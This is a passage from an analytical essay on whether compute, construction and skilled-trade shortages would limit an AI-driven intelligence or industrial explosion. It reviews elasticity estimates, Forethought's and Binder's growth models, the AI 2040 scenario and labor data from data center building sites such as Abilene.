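The elasticity matters much less at first than later. The most pessimistic and most optimistic rows differ by a factor of less than three with 100 times the labor, but by a factor of 200 with a million times. Even the lowest cap allows rapid progress for a time. If software efficiency now triples every year, research at five times the speed would improve it about 240-fold in a year, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. But that cap would rule out the 100,000-fold gain in under a year that Davidson considers possible, because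 such a gain requires research to average eight to ten times its current speed.

The caps also depend on the weight a, which gets less attention. Raising compute's weight from one half to two thirds lowers the cap at ρ = −0.2 from 32 to about 8, and the cap at an elasticity of 0.7 from 5 to less than 3.

In Kokotajlo's survey, AI researchers expected to make a third of their usual progress with a thirtieth of their compute. With equal weights on labor and compute, the formula predicts only a tenth at an elasticity of 0.7 and a little under a fifth at an elasticity of 1. If the researchers are right, labor replaces compute more easily than those elasticities allow, or compute has a weight closer to one third. This is only a rough check, because the researchers were guessing about the effect of having less compute, while the takeoff question is about having more labor.

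### Why Davidson expects a weaker bottleneck

In his note for Forethought, Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap the speed-up at a factor between 2 and 100. He thinks the value for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He gives several reasons for this besides the doubts about factory data described earlier.

Measured elasticities tend to rise with the length of the period studied. A factory that suddenly gets more workers can't do much with them until it reorganizes, but over decades the economy behaves as if ρ were close to 0. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganize their work in days or weeks. That is plausible for planning and coding, but they would also have to test the new methods, and some tests would take compute and time.

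Davidson also finds the low caps themselves hard to believe. He doubts that unlimited brilliant researchers would yield less than a tenfold speed-up, since they could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop failures early and optimize every part of the software. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated the speed-up from making everyone on the staff as good as the best employee instead of the median one. Their median estimate was sixfold, which would exceed the cap of five without any extra chips or people. Eight guesses are weak evidence, and Davidson accepts that a skeptic could hold that the maximum speed is low.

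Another argument is that progress needs only one route that avoids heavy experiments. If large training experiments become the bottleneck, researchers might still advance by extrapolating from small ones, collecting better data, or improving the tools around a finished model. In the formula, the weakest part of the research process limits the whole, whereas Davidson thinks researchers would pick whichever method used the least compute. Some of these routes may offer only limited gains, however. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs on the chips. If it is already 50 percent efficient, perfecting it can only double the speed. Rapid progress can also stall when AI improves only one part of the process. If two necessary steps each use half the compute, eliminating the compute used by one only halves the total.

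The outcome depends mostly on whether better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need. Whitfill and Wu assume they don't, so research compute stays fixed while the automated workforce grows, and they derive the conditions for an explosion in that case. If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor is above 1, r, the returns to research effort, must exceed 1. If the elasticity is exactly 1, r times labor's weight must exceed 1, so with equal weights r must exceed 2. If it is below 1, an explosion happens only if ideas get easier to find so quickly that a constant number of human researchers would also set one off, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

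Under these conditions, progress can slow down even without a cap. At an elasticity of 1, it does so on the computer vision estimate of r, which falls from 1.4 to 0.7. Davidson nonetheless thinks returns would be comfortably high enough to avoid this. That requires r to be well above the computer vision estimate, perhaps because the estimate counts only efficiency gains and leaves out new abilities.

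The result changes if, as Davidson expects, doubling software efficiency also doubles the number of experiments that the same chips can run. Both inputs to the formula then double, so Y doubles whatever the elasticity, and the condition is again r > 1. If the skeptics are right that only tests close in size to the newest systems are informative, the efficiency gains go into bigger tests instead, and both the elasticity and the supply of chips matter again.

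### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor in AI research directly. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and the amount of compute used. They infer the elasticity from how companies respond to prices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to wages, so if it substitutes easily for labor, companies should have bought much more compute per employee.

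In their first version, each 1 percent fall in the price of compute relative to wages went with a 2.58 percent rise in research compute per employee, an elasticity of 2.58. At that value, a shortage of compute wouldn't prevent an explosion. The second version counts near-frontier experiments, which are as large as the company's main training runs. Those runs have grown so fast that each such experiment has become more expensive relative to wages, and the estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

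So the two versions reproduce the disagreement about experiment size without resolving it, and the second has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took OpenAI's 2024 ratio of research to training compute, which a news report put at one to three, and applied it to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments is constant, although the test is meant to show how companies adjust that number. If the ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, the result would not be affected, but if the true ratio changed over the decade, the result could be badly distorted.

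The first version's estimate is fragile too. Better algorithms make research compute go further, as they do training compute, so the effective price of an experiment has probably fallen faster than the rental price of a chip. When Whitfill and Wu adjust compute prices for this in an appendix, the elasticity drops from 2.58 to 0.893. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the new figure is below 1, the most important threshold in their theory. Its standard error is about 0.1. With equal weights, 0.893 implies a cap of about 325, one standard error lower implies a cap of about 14, and one standard error higher implies almost no cap at all. The data are too uncertain to show which view is right, but the re-estimate removes the best evidence that compute is easy to replace.

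### Whether growing compute makes an explosion likelier

Eth and Davidson hold hardware fixed to isolate the effect of software. They add that an intelligence explosion may be even more likely than their analysis suggests, because hardware will in fact keep growing. That doesn't follow if hardware grows at a steady rate. Effective compute is the number of chips multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so the growth factors multiply. If software improves threefold a year and the stock of chips grows 2.25-fold, effective compute grows 6.75-fold every year, which is fast but constant. For growth to accelerate, either software must improve faster and faster, which it would also do on fixed chips, or the chip industry's own growth must speed up, which is a different feedback loop.

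Growing compute does matter if it is the bottleneck. The cap on research speed is proportional to K, so it rises as new data centers open, while ideas get harder to find. In the long run these two effects balance, and software improves at a rate set by the growth of compute. If r = 1 and research compute grows 3.3-fold a year, software efficiency also settles at 3.3-fold growth a year, even with unlimited researchers. Automating research would still bring a one-time gain over the old trend, equal to the cap when r = 1. At an elasticity of 0.7, that gain would be about fivefold if r = 1 and about tenfold if r = 1.4. This may be how Erdil and Barnett reached their claim that such a takeoff would end before efficiency improved tenfold, though Davidson wasn't sure where that figure came from. At ρ = −0.2 and r = 1.4, the gain would be about 130-fold.

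If compute is a bottleneck, there can still be a burst of software progress, but the pace afterwards depends on how fast people or machines can build chips, power plants and data centers. The size of the burst depends on quantities that nobody has measured well.

### Signs of acceleration in 2026

AI companies now use their own systems heavily in research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a change from chatbots that produced short snippets of code to agents that write and edit whole files. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart from OpenAI in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and $600 by late August. This spending measures L, the labor going into research, but doesn't show how much faster the research is going.

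Cunningham and colleagues collect several reports of higher productivity, including gains of 1.4 to 2 times in a METR survey of technical workers and roughly fourfold at Anthropic. Workers estimated their own gains in both cases, and their estimates may be inaccurate. Even if effective labor did increase fourfold, research would speed up only about twofold under the formula above, with equal weights, fixed compute and any elasticity between 0.7 and 1.

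Cunningham and colleagues ask whether such gains could sustain themselves, with AI progress accelerating despite no growth in human labor or compute. Their condition is that the product of three terms must exceed 1. The first is the return to research effort, which is the same quantity as r. The second is how much more research gets done when AI becomes more capable, and the third is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

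They set the first term at 1 because software efficiency and research effort have each been growing about threefold a year. For the third, they use data in which a tenfold gain in efficiency raises the index by about 15 points, so one point corresponds to roughly 15 percent more efficiency. A one-point improvement in AI must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15 percent for the process to sustain itself. They estimate the gain per point from reports of how much AI speeds up engineers. It has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, which is too low, though they think it has been rising.

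The gap between 9 and 15 percent is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that the efficiency of the whole development process improves tenfold a year. Using that figure and leaving the rest unchanged would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, and the condition would already hold. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, each unit of it achieves less than the calibration assumes, and the threshold is higher. In a 2026 note for METR, two of the researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

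Two other works show why visible speed is a poor guide. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations. It can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress can be rapid while it is below 1, for instance because companies are buying more chips. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves algorithms to a robot that helps pick apples. Many observers think agents have so far made only the easy improvements, the low-hanging fruit. If so, their first contributions would overstate how much they could add once those were gone.

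### An experiment that could settle the elasticity

Cunningham and colleagues propose a direct test, in which an AI company randomly assigns research teams different amounts of labor and compute and compares their progress. They note that this would be expensive and suggest two cheaper alternatives. The company could vary the amount of AI labor instead of human labor, or it could ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

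The survey would be too imprecise to estimate the elasticity. With equal weights and fixed compute, doubling the researchers speeds research up by a factor of 1.38 if the elasticity is 0.7 and 1.41 if it is 1, and no manager can guess that precisely. With 100 times the labor, the predicted factors are 3.7 and 10, a difference that a trial could detect. A company could run this trial by giving a team 100 times as many agents, although it couldn't give a team 100 times as many people. It would also need to give some teams more compute but the same number of agents, to estimate compute's weight separately from the elasticity.

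A trial would be informative only if the agents were good enough. METR had six AI models try to speed up the training of a small language model, an open project in which human contributors had already achieved a 33-fold improvement. METR estimates that each further 1 percent takes people about 16 hours of work and costs roughly $2,500, so the agents' budget of up to $10,000 would have paid people for about four such steps. The Decoder reports that the agents made only small contributions. If a hundred weak agents achieve little more than one, they may lack good ideas, and the result would be mistaken for a shortage of compute. Teams of skilled people with the same compute would provide a comparison.

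Such a trial would also have to check whether improvements found in small experiments still work in much larger systems. Gundlach and colleagues, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimate that algorithms for the main stage of training have improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. This supports Erdil's argument that many advances depend on scale. If small experiments predict the results of large ones well, automated researchers could make a lot of progress on existing chips. Only a handful of companies could test this at the largest scale, because it requires a full-size training run.

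## The view that AI will soon speed up construction itself

Automated researchers who ran short of compute would have good reason to work on getting more. They could design better chips, plan building projects and develop robots, and success at any of these would ease the shortage. People who argue this way accept that AI needs fabs, data centers and power plants, but they doubt that building them will keep taking as long as it does now.

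### Three feedback loops

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own progress. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and anything else that doesn't require new hardware. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so the same number of factories produces better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips, which includes mining the materials and building and running the fabs.

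| Loop | Main delay | Construction it needs | Odds that it accelerates | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new system | None | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make the chips | Little | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build fabs | Fabs, data centers, power plants | 80% | 100,000-fold |

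The odds and the room for improvement are very rough guesses by Forethought. The odds assume that AI has taken over all the work in a loop and that no barrier such as regulation holds it back. They are highest for chip production because twice as many robots can build about twice as many fabs, whereas ideas get harder to find. So the loop that depends on construction is the most likely to accelerate once it starts, but it will probably start last because it needs advanced robotics.

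Forethought's account of chip production is mostly about fabs, but more chips also need buildings and electricity. Better chips partly avoid that need because a company can install them in its existing data centers, if the floors can support the racks.

How much construction matters depends on how strong the first two loops are. In one scenario that Forethought finds plausible, they are too weak to accelerate AI progress, which starts at about its 2020 to 2024 pace and speeds up only as robots and fabs multiply. In another, software rapidly improves about a thousandfold, after which slower growth in chips drives progress. Construction would hold AI back from the beginning in the first case, but only after the burst of software progress in the second.

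### AI directing human crews

AI could speed up construction before capable robots exist by directing human workers. Davidson and Hadshar describe this as the first of three stages of accelerating physical production in *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), which they call a rough research note. They expect robots to replace the workers next, and tiny machines eventually to build things faster than any ordinary factory could.

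In the first stage, workers would wear cameras and microphones, perhaps just a phone. An AI system could watch each person work and give advice on the spot. It could also study the recordings to find better methods, and coordinate many people on a complicated project by adjusting the plan as they worked.

Moravec's paradox supports this idea. Someone with no training can climb a ladder, feel whether a bolt is tight and thread a cable around an obstacle, all hard tasks for machines. That person doesn't know which cable to run or how to connect it safely, but an AI system might. If apprentices spend most of their four or five years acquiring knowledge, good instructions could considerably shorten the wait for new electricians. Instructions would help less in a trade such as welding, where much of the skill is manual. Davidson and Hadshar don't examine individual trades, so they leave open how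 much data center work depends mainly on knowledge and how much on manual skill.

They estimate that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold, and the forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* adds that this could happen within a few years. The estimate has three parts:

- Better-directed workers would produce about twice as much. Laborers in the United States earn between $13 and $26 an hour, and the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
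- Better-run organizations would produce about three times as much, because the top firms are about that much more productive than the average firm.
- The number of manual workers could double as people leave office jobs that AI has taken over.

The product is 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to 10. But these figures measure how much workers and firms differ today, and nobody has shown that instructions from AI would close the gaps. Some of a top firm's lead probably comes from better equipment, and some from better workers, whom the estimate has already counted. Doubling the workforce also achieves little without tools and materials for the new workers. However, AI might raise workers above the level of today's best, which Davidson and Hadshar mention as a reason to round up.

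For data centers, even a much smaller gain would be useful. Under the CSIS study's assumptions, doubling each worker's output would cut the skilled labor needed to build 10 GW of data centers and their power plants from about 110,000 person-years to 55,000. But if annual additions doubled every year, a one-time doubling of output would offset only one year of growth, and a one-time tenfold gain a little over three. Better instructions on site also wouldn't shorten the wait for a gas turbine, though better-run turbine factories might.

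### How fast robots could multiply

Once robots can do all manual work, they can build the factories that make more robots. The most recent doubling of the number of robots in the world took six years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that with today's physical technology and plentiful AI to control the machines, the first doublings would take about a year each.

Davidson and Hadshar reach this figure in two ways. In 2022 the value that American manufacturers added equaled about half the value of their buildings and equipment, so at that rate the sector could reproduce its capital in about two years. Better management by AI might shorten this to a year or less. The second method starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. If it works day and night at twice an average worker's pace, it does work worth about $240,000 a year and pays for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots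 in five months would mean building their factories in weeks, so they lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. They then cut it to about a year, because AI would also replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's cost.

Their conclusions aren't quite consistent. They end the same appendix by saying that the first doublings will probably take "a few years". They also expect growth to accelerate, because producing more of something usually makes it cheaper. Judging by other industries, they think the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled.

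### How an economy without workers could copy itself

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, uses government statistics to answer the same question in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026). His main source is the US input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. An aluminum smelter, for example, buys ore, electricity and machining. Other tables record the buildings and equipment each industry owns and how quickly they wear out.

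An economy with a single product shows how the calculation works. Suppose machines worth $100 produce $100 of new machines a year. The economy uses up $40 of these as materials and another $10 to replace worn-out machines, which leaves $50 to add to the stock. If it reinvests continuously, the stock grows at a rate of 0.5 a year and doubles in about 17 months.

With many industries, the same balance becomes

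x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists every industry's output, and g is the growth rate. A gives the materials each industry uses per dollar of output, D gives the replacements for worn-out capital, and B gives the buildings and equipment the industry needs. Only one mix of industries allows all of them to grow at the same rate, and that rate is the fastest the economy can sustain. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out this theory in the 1930s.

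The equation leaves out human labor, so Binder adds the cost of replacing it. He assumes a robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four people, since it can run almost all the time. A server with eight chips provides enough computing power for about 130 workers. That figure depends on the computing power of the human brain, for which plausible estimates span four orders of magnitude. But in a version where plants run around the clock, making both robots and compute ten times as expensive would lengthen the doubling time only from about 11 months to 18.

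The table shows how long the economy would take to double as Binder adds more realistic costs. Each row includes the costs in the rows above it.

| Included in the calculation | Doubling time with plants running as now (years) | Running around the clock, with stops for maintenance (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Cost of robots and compute | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
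| Delays before new capital is usable | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Part of output goes to consumption | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The economy in Binder's model can grow quickly despite construction delays. Binder assumes an average delay of six months for structures, which corresponds to a building time of about a year because materials arrive throughout a project. By the same reasoning, the 18 to 24 months needed for a conventional data center would mean an average delay of 9 to 12 months. Even with delays of one year for structures and three months for equipment, the economy doubles in about 1.2 years if plants run around the clock and mining gets no costlier. Slow projects tie up capital, but the economy can run more of them at once, as the developer did with the eight buildings at Abilene.

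The consumption row is the least certain, because it depends on how much people choose to save. A commenter on *AI Industrial Takeoff*, a forum copy of the first part of the series, asked who would want a new car every other day. Others replied that an arms race could use up any amount of output. It is easier to see who would want more compute, since AI companies already buy it as fast as they can.

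Binder finds that energy is the hardest thing to expand. With plants running around the clock, an economy that kept using fossil fuels at today's costs would double in 11 months, while one that replaced them with solar panels and batteries would take about a year and a half. Binder also calculates how long each industry needs to produce enough to replace its own capital, counting everything its suppliers use. In a solar-powered economy, electricity generation takes about 19 months and machine tool factories about one month.

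Even if the whole economy doubled every year, it would grow more slowly than computing capacity at the largest AI site, which has recently grown 3.3-fold a year. That pace was possible because chips improved and AI started as a tiny industry that could take workers, power and money from others. Binder's rate would matter most once that pace was no longer possible and computing capacity could grow only as fast as the industries that supply it.

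### The first years of the build-out

Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines to grow at that speed. Binder calculates the quickest route from the current mix of industries to the one that grows fastest in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He assumes that the technology for full automation is ready on the first day and that nobody's living standards fall.

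Machinery and metals double within months, because the United States makes so little of them compared with what rapid growth would need. Energy, again the slowest of the important sectors, doubles in 2.4 years with no construction delays and plants running around the clock. If new capital takes half a year to become useful and people reinvest half of what they produce, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3.

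These results conflict with the tenfold gain that Davidson and Hadshar expect from AI-directed human labor. In Binder's fastest case, robots do all the work and plants run day and night, yet energy output takes 4.9 years to grow eightfold. Extra labor can't raise output much until there is more equipment. A tenfold increase within a few years would therefore also need better production methods, which Binder leaves out of these results. He considers some of them in the third part of the series, such as bringing average plants up to the standard of the best and building cheaper equipment that doesn't last as long.

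Building the robots also takes time. Their number grows from near zero to about 20 million by the fourth year. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots had ever been made as of 2025. Going from 100,000 to 20 million takes between seven and eight doublings, or about one every six months. Binder compares his result with an analysis by Epoch AI, which found that established kinds of robot have doubled every 10 to 16 months. At that pace, reaching 20 million would take six to ten years. In the same analysis, Epoch AI considers production of 5 to 15 million humanoids a year plausible by 2030, but only if demand jumps sharply.

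Even on this optimistic account, the boom would begin with greater competition for skilled human builders. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) writes that investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, prices of physical goods would rise, and more people might take factory jobs.

The model may also miss shortages of particular machines because, to keep the calculation manageable, Binder groups the economy into 71 industries and treats each one's output as a single good. Gas turbines, for example, are part of machinery, which doubles within months in the model, but buyers wait years for some turbines. The enormous demand that Binder describes might overcome manufacturers' reluctance to expand, but they would still need specialized factories.

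The same problem could affect advanced chips. Another commenter on *AI Industrial Takeoff* argued that chip production could well be the main bottleneck, because it is very complex and has long lead times. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so the economy could compensate for long lead times by building more capacity. He acknowledged that he hadn't investigated the question in detail and that the problem might be hidden within a larger sector in his data. Chips could still be hard to expand despite their small share of cost, and they are essential to AI.

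### The skilled labor inside equipment

Data center builders spend far more on equipment than on wages, but making the equipment also takes labor, so cheaper labor could still lower their costs considerably. In *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, an engineer replies to Erdil that complex machines are expensive largely because of the skilled labor at every stage of their supply chains. For example, an MRI scanner can cost more than $1 million because specialists make its magnet in small numbers, using equipment that other specialists also made in small numbers. If skilled labor became free, such machines could become much cheaper, and the stock of capital could grow faster than it ever has.

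The engineer worked out the scanner's costs with the help of an AI model and doesn't trust the exact figures. "Skilled labor" also covers both design and manual work, so an AI system that could only think would remove the cost of designing a transformer but not of winding its coils. The argument is also about costs, and a cheaper machine can still take a long time to arrive.

For comparison, the engineer notes that South Korea's stock of physical capital grew by about 13.2 percent a year at the height of its boom, and that China's electricity output grew by about 14.2 percent a year from 2004 to 2007. At those rates, South Korea's capital would double in 5.6 years and China's electricity output in 5.2. Binder forecasts a first doubling of energy in four to five years, or 15 to 19 percent a year, which is only slightly faster than China's growth with human crews. His second doubling, at about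 35 percent a year, would be more than twice as fast as China's growth.

A reader of the engineer's essay replied that people would still want to decide what to build and check the results, which takes time. The reader cited Google, where AI wrote 30 percent of the code but development was only 10 percent faster.

### What *AI 2040* assumes

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, also features rapid physical growth. The team presents its "Plan A" as a recommendation, and *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls it a wish list. In the scenario, the United States and China make a verified deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the deal would prohibit a rapid takeoff driven by automated research, so that AI kept improving at closer to its historical pace. If the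 deal broke down, the compute built under it would be destroyed, for instance with kill switches controlled by the rival country.

The stock of compute keeps growing quickly in the meantime, partly because robots build infrastructure. One reader objected that this requires several things to go right together: investment must not collapse, shortages of chips and grid connections must not last for years, and robots must learn to build and run power plants, fabs and mines reliably. The reader also found the scenario somewhat circular, since better robots depend on AI progress, which depends on data centers that robots build.

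The scenario's defenders replied that those shortages slow growth, but not enough to prevent the rates they assume. They also argued that if AI companies are close to automating AI research, they are probably close to having robots that can build power plants and fabs. Another reader, who had spent a lot of time in industrial settings, thought this was far too quick. The reader wrote that even a basic task such as folding sheet metal is very hard for a machine to learn, and that permits and supplies of materials would hold up an automated factory for years.

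In their reply, the defenders assume that robotics will follow soon after automated research, which is much of what proponents of the construction view deny. Forethought also expects AI progress to reach physical work last. The deal might lengthen the gap between automated research and robotics by restraining the automated research that could otherwise solve robotics, but it would also give engineers ten more years to work on robots.

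### From thinking to building

Binder's growth rates describe an economy in which machines already do all the work, and he doesn't say when that will happen. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, writes that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". Binder largely agrees. He writes that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right. He doesn't think current AI systems are close to doing all human cognitive work, and his attempts to automate his own job have failed.

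Binder argues that once AI can do all remote work, robots will follow quickly. People have used remote-controlled machines since the late 1940s to handle radioactive material, and later to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees have farmed and welded with simple metal hooks. These examples show that crude hands can do skilled work under good control, so Binder concludes that machines mainly lack intelligence. But the examples rely on human control, which Erdil thinks evolution refined and machines will struggle to match. Binder's definition of AI that can do any remote job would include steering a robot from a distance, so an AI system that couldn't do this wouldn't yet qualify. The uncertainty about robots then becomes uncertainty about when such AI will arrive.

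Full automation may not be necessary for fast growth. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other tasks could move into it, and production could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* finds that growth could surge even if people remained a bottleneck in some tasks, provided automation happened within about ten years, though it describes the cost of robot hardware as uncertain.

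The 20-fold figure is too high if construction is the task that remains. Construction makes up 4.7 percent of output today but 19.5 percent in Binder's fastest-growing economy, which is constantly building factories. If about one worker in 20 is in construction and everyone else joins them, construction could grow 20-fold. But each unit of total output would need about four times as much construction, so the whole economy could grow only about fivefold. Binder warns against taking these shares too literally, because prices would change. The new builders would also need training or very good instructions from AI.

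Data centers would reach that limit much later than the whole economy, because they need only a small part of its labor. If each robot did the work of four people, about 27,500 robots could supply in a year the 110,000 person-years of labor behind 10 GW of data centers and power plants. The AI industry would need far fewer than twenty million robots for its own construction, so it could automate its sites years before the rest of the economy, provided that the first robots could do the work of an electrician or a pipefitter.

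## Whether a shortage of skilled tradespeople is slowing data centers

Contractors, unions and technology companies all complain of a shortage of skilled tradespeople, but some mean that electricians and pipefitters are hard to hire, some that they cost more, and some that data centers open late because there aren't enough workers. Only delays would show that labor limits the growth of compute, because a developer can struggle to hire electricians, pay them double and still finish the building before power is available. There is good evidence that hiring is hard and that pay is rising, but very little that measures delays at data centers.

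### How hard the trades are to hire

The most detailed recent evidence on hiring is the *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026) from the Associated General Contractors of America (AGC). The AGC and NCCER, a construction training organization, surveyed construction firms in July and August, and 1,830 people answered at least part of the questionnaire. The survey found that 87 percent of firms had openings for hourly craft workers, meaning tradespeople and laborers, and half of those firms said the jobs were harder to fill than a year earlier. Electricians were the hardest to hire, with 81 percent of firms that had openings for them reporting difficulty.

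Data centers are part of the reason. When the AGC asked about their effects, 58 percent of firms reported more competition for skilled workers, 49 percent more pressure on wages, 36 percent openings that were harder to fill, and 30 percent higher turnover. It is unclear whether these percentages are of all firms that reported on the effects of data centers or only of contractors that do data center work, because the AGC describes them both ways. Only 28 percent of respondents had done such work in the past year. If the percentages cover only those contractors, the 36 percent with harder-to-fill openings would be about a tenth of all respondents.

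The respondents were also volunteers, and firms with hiring trouble have more reason to reply. The AGC campaigns for training money and work visas. Still, firms reported trouble hiring even in a soft market, when 37 percent had cut their staff by at least 5 percent and 34 percent had expanded it by at least that much. That suggests a shortage of particular skills more than of construction workers in general.

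Companies that run finished data centers compete with builders for some of the same workers. TechRadar's *US data center firms are struggling to fill technician vacancies* (2026) describes a survey in which 53 percent of operators had trouble filling jobs, up from 46 percent a year earlier. Electrical skills were among the hardest to find.

### Where the figure of 349,000 comes from

News reports on the shortage usually cite an estimate by another trade association, Associated Builders and Contractors (ABC), that construction needs 349,000 new workers in 2026. According to ABC's *Methodology* (2026), the group forecasts how much construction spending will rise after inflation, allows about 3,450 jobs for each extra $1 billion, and adds the number of workers it expects to retire. Most of the 349,000 comes from retirements, according to Metal Construction News' *Construction Industry Needs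 349K Workers To Meet Demand* (2026).

ABC's figure is a forecast of how many people the industry must recruit over a year, mostly to replace workers who leave. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US government's source for employment data, counted 247,000 construction vacancies in March 2026 and a preliminary 330,000 in May. The May count is close to ABC's figure, but it measures jobs open at one moment rather than recruits needed over a year. Contractors also hired about 360,000 people in May alone, though many presumably came from other contractors.

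Articles about data centers often put the shortage at 439,000 workers. That was the forecast for 2025 from Associated Builders and Contractors (ABC), reported in FloorDaily's *Construction Industry Needs 439,000 New Workers in 2025* (2025). ABC had estimated more than half a million for each of the previous two years, according to Construction Dive's *Construction’s new worker demand drops to 350,000 in 2026*. In its January 2025 release, ABC also predicted a need for 499,000 workers in 2026, but a year later it cut that to about 350,000. The estimate fell during the data center boom because it follows construction spending as a whole. ABC expects it to rise to 456,000 in 2027.

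ABC's ratio of 3,450 jobs per $1 billion also seems too high for data centers, where much of the money buys electrical and cooling equipment. Converge Digest reports that the joint venture behind the eight buildings at Abilene is worth $15 billion. At ABC's ratio, spending that much would take about 52,000 person-years of construction work. Even if the peak crew of 9,000 had been on site for all 29 months, they would have worked under 22,000 person-years. The comparison is rough, since ABC adjusts its dollars for inflation and the $15 billion may cover more than construction.

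### What data center contractors pay

Scotty Wristen, who owns an electrical firm in Abilene, told The Texas Tribune (2026) in April that he could afford to pay workers $20 an hour. Contractors at the data center paid $35, plus overtime and a daily allowance, and he had lost five workers to them. In late November, he told CNBC that they paid "at least triple" what he could, as quoted in Townhall's *Critics Said AI Data Centers Don't Create Enough Jobs* (2026).

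Both statements could describe the same wage. An electrician who works 60 hours a week at $35 an hour, with time and a half after the first 40, earns $2,450. That is just over three times the $800 someone would earn for 40 hours at Wristen's rate. Wristen said the people who left were getting more hours.

Part of the gap also comes from low pay in Abilene. The median U.S. electrician earned $63,190 a year in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, or about $30 an hour for full-time work. The data center's basic rate was only about 15 percent higher.

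Pay is also rising more widely. In the AGC survey, 55 percent of firms raised craft workers' base pay by more than the year before. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, finds that building costs rose by more than 7 percent in a year in Dallas, Baltimore and Pittsburgh, compared with 3.9 percent nationally. It links the difference to data centers straining local suppliers, but building costs include both materials and labor, so the increase can't all be attributed to wages.

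### Which projects are late

Some well-placed people say a lack of workers delays data centers. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Fortune (2026) that the electrician shortage had become "a leading barrier to data center construction". PwC's *The real risk to the AI economy* says the wait for grid connections is increasingly secondary to finding people to build. Neither gives measurements of delay. By contrast, a foreman with a crew of more than 250 electricians says in Data Center Frontier's *Views from the Ground*, a sponsored article, that data center sites are better managed than others and rarely overrun.

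In the AGC's survey, 42 percent of firms said worker shortages had delayed their projects, more than cited any other cause, while 29 percent cited long waits for electrical equipment. Among firms that work on data centers, the availability of workers or subcontractors was also the most common challenge. This is the best evidence that labor causes delay, but the 42 percent covers all kinds of construction, including roads and schools, and counts firms that had any delay from worker shortages, however short. The figure fell slightly from 45 percent a year earlier, while data center construction was growing.

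Delays elsewhere may even result from data centers staying on schedule. If a data center contractor outbids a homebuilder for electricians, the homebuilder finishes late and reports a labor shortage. Gene Lantrip, who builds homes in Abilene, told the Tribune that a house takes him two months longer than it did before the data centers came. His electrician had lost two lead workers and several helpers to data centers. In November Wristen said that a company had lost 42 workers in one day. These are two businessmen's accounts, and the second is hearsay, but similar reports come from other states. *Data center build-out creates new stress test for Georgia construction firms* (Hansen, 2026) describes a survey that found data centers were drawing skilled workers away from other developments.

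The data centers at Abilene were late, as the homes were. In March 2025 Crusoe expected to energize the first two buildings in the first half of that year, but according to Epoch AI they began operating in September and December. Buildings are energized before they begin operating, so the delay may be shorter than it looks. The other six were due by mid-2026, and the last two apparently opened around November 1. The campus therefore ran at least four months late. Lantrip's houses ran two months late, though that is a longer delay relative to the time it takes to build a house. Crusoe has not published a cause for the campus's delay.

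Staffing figures suggest that Crusoe could recruit workers, because it exceeded its own forecast. It had about 2,000 workers on site in March 2025 and expected to reach nearly 5,000. By August it had more than 5,600, according to Crusoe's *An inside look at the Abilene AI data center* (2025), and it later had 7,000 a day, with a peak above 9,000. But Crusoe may have needed the extra workers because the job took more labor than it expected or because it was trying to catch up, and there could have been a shortage in one trade even though the total was high.

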